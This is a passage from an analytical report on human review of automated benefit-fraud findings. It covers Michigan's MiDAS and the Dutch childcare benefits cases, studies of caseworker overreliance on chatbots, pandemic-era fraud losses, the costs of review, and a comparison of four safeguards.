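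| 0.01 | 321 | 680 | 5,990 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A perfect reviewer would have had a 93 percent chance of discovering the problem by checking one automated finding, and a 99.5 percent chance by checking two. Even a reviewer who missed nine errors in ten would probably have caught one by checking 31 cases.

But that weak reviewer would have badly underestimated the problem. They would have recognised about three of the 29 or so wrong findings in the sample. They might then have told their manager that the system was right 90 percent of the time, and the manager could easily have dismissed the three errors as glitches.

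Approving every case requires a much better reviewer than sampling does. A sample only has to show that something is wrong, and the agency can then stop and investigate. If the same weak reviewer had to approve each finding, about 840 of the 930 wrong findings each month would still have gone out.

The formula also assumes that recognising one error is independent of recognising the next, but a reviewer who misses one kind of error is likely to miss it again. Someone who notices wrong addresses but trusts averaged wages will miss the averaging error in every file.

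### Reviewers who have to apply the same rule

A reviewer who must apply the rule that caused an error is unlikely to catch it, so *d* is close to zero. A UIA examiner bound by the logic tree could have caught only cases where MiDAS had departed from it, such as by failing to read a reply, and only by checking the separate filing system.

The Dutch inspectors looked at a sample, and all eight of the Dadim files they copied from gave grounds for further investigation. Anyone checking for gaps in the paperwork would have concluded that the whole group was suspect, but officials eventually found fraud in only about one family in ten.

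To be useful, a reviewer would have had to ask a question the rules left out. In Michigan, the question was whether any evidence showed that the claimant had lied, and in the Netherlands it was how much money the gap in the paperwork involved. An official who asked this about the parent with the €500 gap would have seen that a €10,000 clawback was absurd, but would also have needed permission to reduce it.

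### Do officials correct a machine or confirm it?

Recent experiments have had mixed results, and none of those described here tested officials approving fraud findings. The closest in subject, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefit rules. These caseworkers help people apply and do not decide claims. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the accuracy of the suggestions from 53 to 100 percent.

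Caseworkers who worked alone scored 49 percent, and those with the most accurate chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38 percent of the time, and seeing the wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help, accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30 percent.

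The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions regardless of how accurate it was.

When the suggestion was wrong, caseworkers still chose the right answer about 19 percent of the time. If we use that as a rough value for *d*, a sample of 16 automated MiDAS findings would be enough to reveal an error with 95 percent probability. But if such reviewers had checked every case, about 750 of the 930 wrong findings would still have gone out each month. The 19 percent may overstate how well the caseworkers spotted errors, since random guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent. A real examiner might do better, though, because they could look things up and phone the client, which the caseworkers could not.

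Child protection workers did better in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 observations. An algorithm gave some workers real-time support as they decided which reports to investigate. Those workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. They used the algorithm to inform their own judgment, which is a different job from signing off a finding a computer has already made.

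Unemployment insurance staff also edited machine-written drafts. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight Colorado adjudicators, the officials who decide disputed claims. The adjudicators drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers in 200 old cases, using a language model in some weeks but not in others. All eight reported that they had to edit the model's drafts. Across 788 drafts, the tool saved a statistically insignificant average of four seconds, and quality reviewers who did not know which drafts the model had helped with found no overall improvement.

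A side result is more relevant to MiDAS. Reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to those the state had originally sent, by 56 percent to 26. The adjudicators in the trial were not under pressure from a backlog, and may have been more skilled or careful than usual. If having more time partly explains the better questions, an agency that adds an approval step without adding staff will benefit much less from it.

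Reading files one at a time is also a poor way to detect discrimination. Escobar-Planas and Hupont tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they followed advice from a discriminatory AI as readily as advice from one designed to be fair. A Dutch official could have handled every selected application correctly without noticing that the model selected too many single parents and people without Dutch nationality, because detecting that required comparing the selected group with everyone else.

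Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, studied a profiling algorithm in Polish job centres and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how well staff could oversee it. CSG's plan for MiDAS would have made findings easier to accept than to reject, which shows how policy can undermine a check.

### What happened when Michigan relaxed its controls

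The pandemic is the best reason to worry about an agency that checks too little. When weekly claims reached 77 times their normal level in 2020, politicians of both parties urged the UIA to pay quickly. That April, its leaders told the governor's office that there was a trade-off between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments. The state then paid an estimated $3.9 billion to more than 347,000 people it later ruled ineligible, according to Michigan Public's *Audit*, which covers the Auditor General's November 2021 report.

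A later audit found that the agency paid $10.2 billion, about a quarter of its $40 billion in payments, to people who were "ineligible or potentially ineligible," Bridge Michigan reported. Some of these people may have been eligible, so the figure is not an estimate of fraud. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that $2.8 billion went to claims that probably involved impostors and another $5.7 billion to claims that probably involved intentional misrepresentation.

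In its reply to the auditors, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained part of what went wrong. On 28 March 2020 it began moving its entire investigations division to other work. From 5 April to 19 May, a programming error allowed people to file a claim and receive a first payment on the same day, before the fraud software had screened the claim. According to Bridge Michigan, however, the auditors found that the agency had removed fraud controls to process claims faster. The agency's director at the time, Steve Gray, had helped to expose the false fraud findings.

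WHMI's *Rep. Woolford's Subcommittee Finds Billions in MI Unemployment Fraud* reports that in October 2026 Jason Woolford, a Republican state representative, accused the governor's administration of deliberately turning off fraud detection. Woolford also described the $10.2 billion as money paid to children, people over 80 and prisoners, but the audit's total covers everyone who was or might have been ineligible.

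One figure in the agency's defence is doubtful. The agency told the auditors that more than 99.54 percent of the impostor fraud took place in the first 90 days, and it also reported that 0.46 percent of benefits paid in the following year probably went to impostors. The two percentages add to exactly 100 although they measure different things, so the agency may have derived the first from the second by mistake.

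The UIA also stopped far too many payments. In 2020 it flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud and froze payments for weeks or months, according to Bridge Michigan. One claimant, Tonya Bosman, tried to upload proof of identity more than 30 times. By then staff had to review every fraud accusation, but the agency could freeze a payment without making one. For someone with no other income, a freeze had much the same effect as the Dutch "soft stop".

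*Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, an article from the free-market news outlet Michigan Capitol Confidential, reports that about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open on 8 December 2022. The agency had paid nothing in nearly 80 percent of them, which leaves roughly 160,000 with money at stake. However, the article's other totals, 2.1 million investigations with 72.7 percent closed, imply that only about 570,000 were still open. The auditors found that investigators had not tried to recover money in 96.7 percent of the cases they sampled.

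The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency partly agreed with the audit. It objected that the auditors had picked five of the cases from claims already known to involve organised crime, and it blamed MiDAS, which could not impose penalties on some federal pandemic claims. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) cites 162 people charged and more than $90 million recovered. The recovered money is about 3 percent of the estimated impostor fraud.

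Most of these losses came from paying claimants without checking them. Checking the agency's accusations would not have caused those losses. An agency can verify identities before it pays and still have an examiner approve each penalty. But both jobs need trained staff, and in a crisis there are too few. In spring 2020 the UIA resolved only 20 percent of 37,000 disputed eligibility cases within three weeks, compared with an average of 74 percent over the previous five years.

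Careful review may also let some fraud go unpunished. In 2018, three years after the shutdown, the UIA opened 4,506 investigations and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties, less than twice what MiDAS had charged Khadija Cole over a single claim. From January to late 2023, it opened almost 31,000 investigations and imposed $12.5 million. The 2018 penalty total seems too low for a state of Michigan's size, although these totals may not cover every type of case.

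### What a check costs

A federal grant gives a rough idea of what reviewers cost. In September 2023 the UIA received $2.6 million to hire 30 temporary fraud staff until the following June and to pay for a reporting dashboard. The staff therefore cost less than $87,000 each for nine months.

If an examiner needed an hour to check each finding and had 140 hours a month for the task, the UIA would have needed 22 examiners to check the roughly 3,100 fraud findings it issued each month under MiDAS, including those that involved staff. The agency had chosen to cut staff instead. At the grant's rate, the examiners would have cost about $4.7 million over the 22 months, less than a quarter of the later $20 million settlement. If each case took three hours, the cost would have been about $14 million, still less than the settlement.

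The 300 or so CAF 11 files would have kept two officials busy for about a month at an hour each.

The pandemic backlog was much larger. At the same hour per case, 800,000 investigations would take about 480 people working for a year and cost about $55 million. If the agency started with the 160,000 cases in which it had paid money, that first group would take about 95 people and $11 million. These are minimum figures, because identity theft investigations often take far longer than an hour.

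Besides costing money, checking every claimant before payment delays honest people. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made by phone for three days to check for fraud. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the policy slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent and found two probably fraudulent claims out of more than 110,000 made by phone. Delaying a penalty does less damage, but only if benefits continue in the meantime, so that claimants can still pay their rent.

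*How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,200 Americans. On average, respondents would accept about 192 ineligible people receiving help to avoid 1,000 eligible people missing out. In the first MiDAS review, the UIA upheld about 70 findings for every 1,000 it reversed. By the respondents' standard, the agency would have done better to cancel all the automated findings. The comparison is loose, because some people with reversed findings had still been overpaid.

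The public's average opinion can also be a poor guide to what benefit claimants would accept. Dong, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and colleagues surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. The public generally accepted slightly less accurate decisions in return for faster ones. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI in welfare decisions, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness.

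### Four safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it would have stopped in Michigan | What it would have stopped in the Netherlands | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An examiner who is free to say no approves every case | Fraud findings based on silence or averaged wages | Stopping a whole group's allowances without reading the files | Full clawbacks under the all-or-nothing rule |
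| Sampling before launch | The same findings, before anyone received one | Action based on the guess that 80 percent of a group was "bad" | Faults that appear later |
| No collection until an appeal is decided | Seizures from people who had appealed | Collection during objections that took years | People who never saw the notice |
| Automatic shutdown when reversals rise | Roughly the last year of automated findings | Very little | Everyone sanctioned before the shutdown |

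Testing a sample of cases before launch offers the most protection for the least money. The UIA could have run MiDAS on a few dozen old claims without sending any notices, and asked examiners who were not bound by the logic trees to decide the same cases. Magesh and colleagues note that quality teams in unemployment insurance already audit a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter, so the method was familiar. The agency would have had to repeat the test after each change to the software or data.

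Amsterdam tested its own fraud detection system, Smart Check, before deciding whether to rely on it. The program searched municipal records for signs that a welfare application needed investigation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The city later abandoned the project (Rainforest Journalism Fund, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

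A sample could also have tested Hans Blokpoel's 80/20 estimate. If 80 percent of Dadim's customers had been fraudsters, the chance of finding three or fewer among ten chosen at random would have been under one in a thousand. At the rate officials eventually found, about 12 percent, the chance was 98 percent. But the reviewers would have had to look for fraud, not just missing timesheets.

Pausing collection during appeals would have helped Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the UIA took while he was contesting the finding. It would not have helped the many more people who did not appeal, unless the agency also had to confirm that they had received the notice. For Dutch parents, the pause would also have had to keep monthly payments going, because the worst damage in CAF 11 came from losing those payments rather than from debt collection.

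Michigan has since used this safeguard on a large scale. The UIA halted collection on claims filed since March 2020 while it dealt with protests and appeals, and by December 2023 it had refunded more than $13 million. A court order required at least part of this. The agency spent most of a year changing MiDAS to comply, a change that affected more than 1.8 million claimants. Building a hold into a new system therefore takes much less work than adding one to an old system.

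An automatic shutdown would need a rule that managers could not dispute. For example, the agency might have to switch off automated findings if it lost more than half of the first 20 fraud appeals. Since judges upheld only 8 percent of the UIA's fraud findings, MiDAS would almost certainly have failed that test. If the twentieth decision had come by August 2014, a year before the actual shutdown, the rule would have prevented about 11,000 wrong automated findings.

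Michigan's UIA often conceded at the hearing and later withdrew thousands of cases, so a shutdown rule that counted only judges' rulings would have missed those cases. A count of new fraud findings would have given a warning sooner than any appeal, because findings rose to about five times the usual number. In the Netherlands, a shutdown rule based on reversals would have failed because the highest court agreed with the Benefits office on the all-or-nothing rule for eight years.

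### What replaced MiDAS

MiUI, the Deloitte system that replaced MiDAS in November 2026, automates routine work such as filing claims and certifying for benefits. Briscoe reported that state officials want this to free staff for complicated cases. The system launched later than the mid-December 2025 date given in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Employers can get an early look at UIA’s upcoming computer system* (2025).

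Some features of the new system address old failures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) has rewritten its forms and letters in plain language, which should help if they also tell claimants what they are accused of. The agency also lists automated reports and dashboards. Julia Dale, the agency's director in 2022, expected the system to show what was going on "in real-time", according to WKAR's *UIA names Deloitte to replace current unemployment system* (2022). Managers could use such data to spot a sudden rise in fraud findings or reversals, but the agency has not announced a threshold at which it would have to stop.

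The agency also promotes MiUI's "robust anti-fraud capabilities". In the launch announcement, as Daily Press reported it, the UIA did not explain how they work, what an examiner sees before approving a fraud finding, or how easily the examiner can reject one. State law still requires someone to examine the evidence of intent.

The launch of MiDAS produced a small test of human review. The UIA warned that the changeover might cause some workers to receive notices about late certification. It promised to review each case individually and expected to excuse most of them. It also urged workers to answer any questionnaire promptly but did not explain what would happen if they didn't.

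The agency is introducing MiUI under renewed pressure to find fraud. Mulvihill (2026), in *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*, reports that in June 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor told states to combat unemployment fraud or face penalties. The same department had forced Michigan to reopen its old cases a decade earlier.
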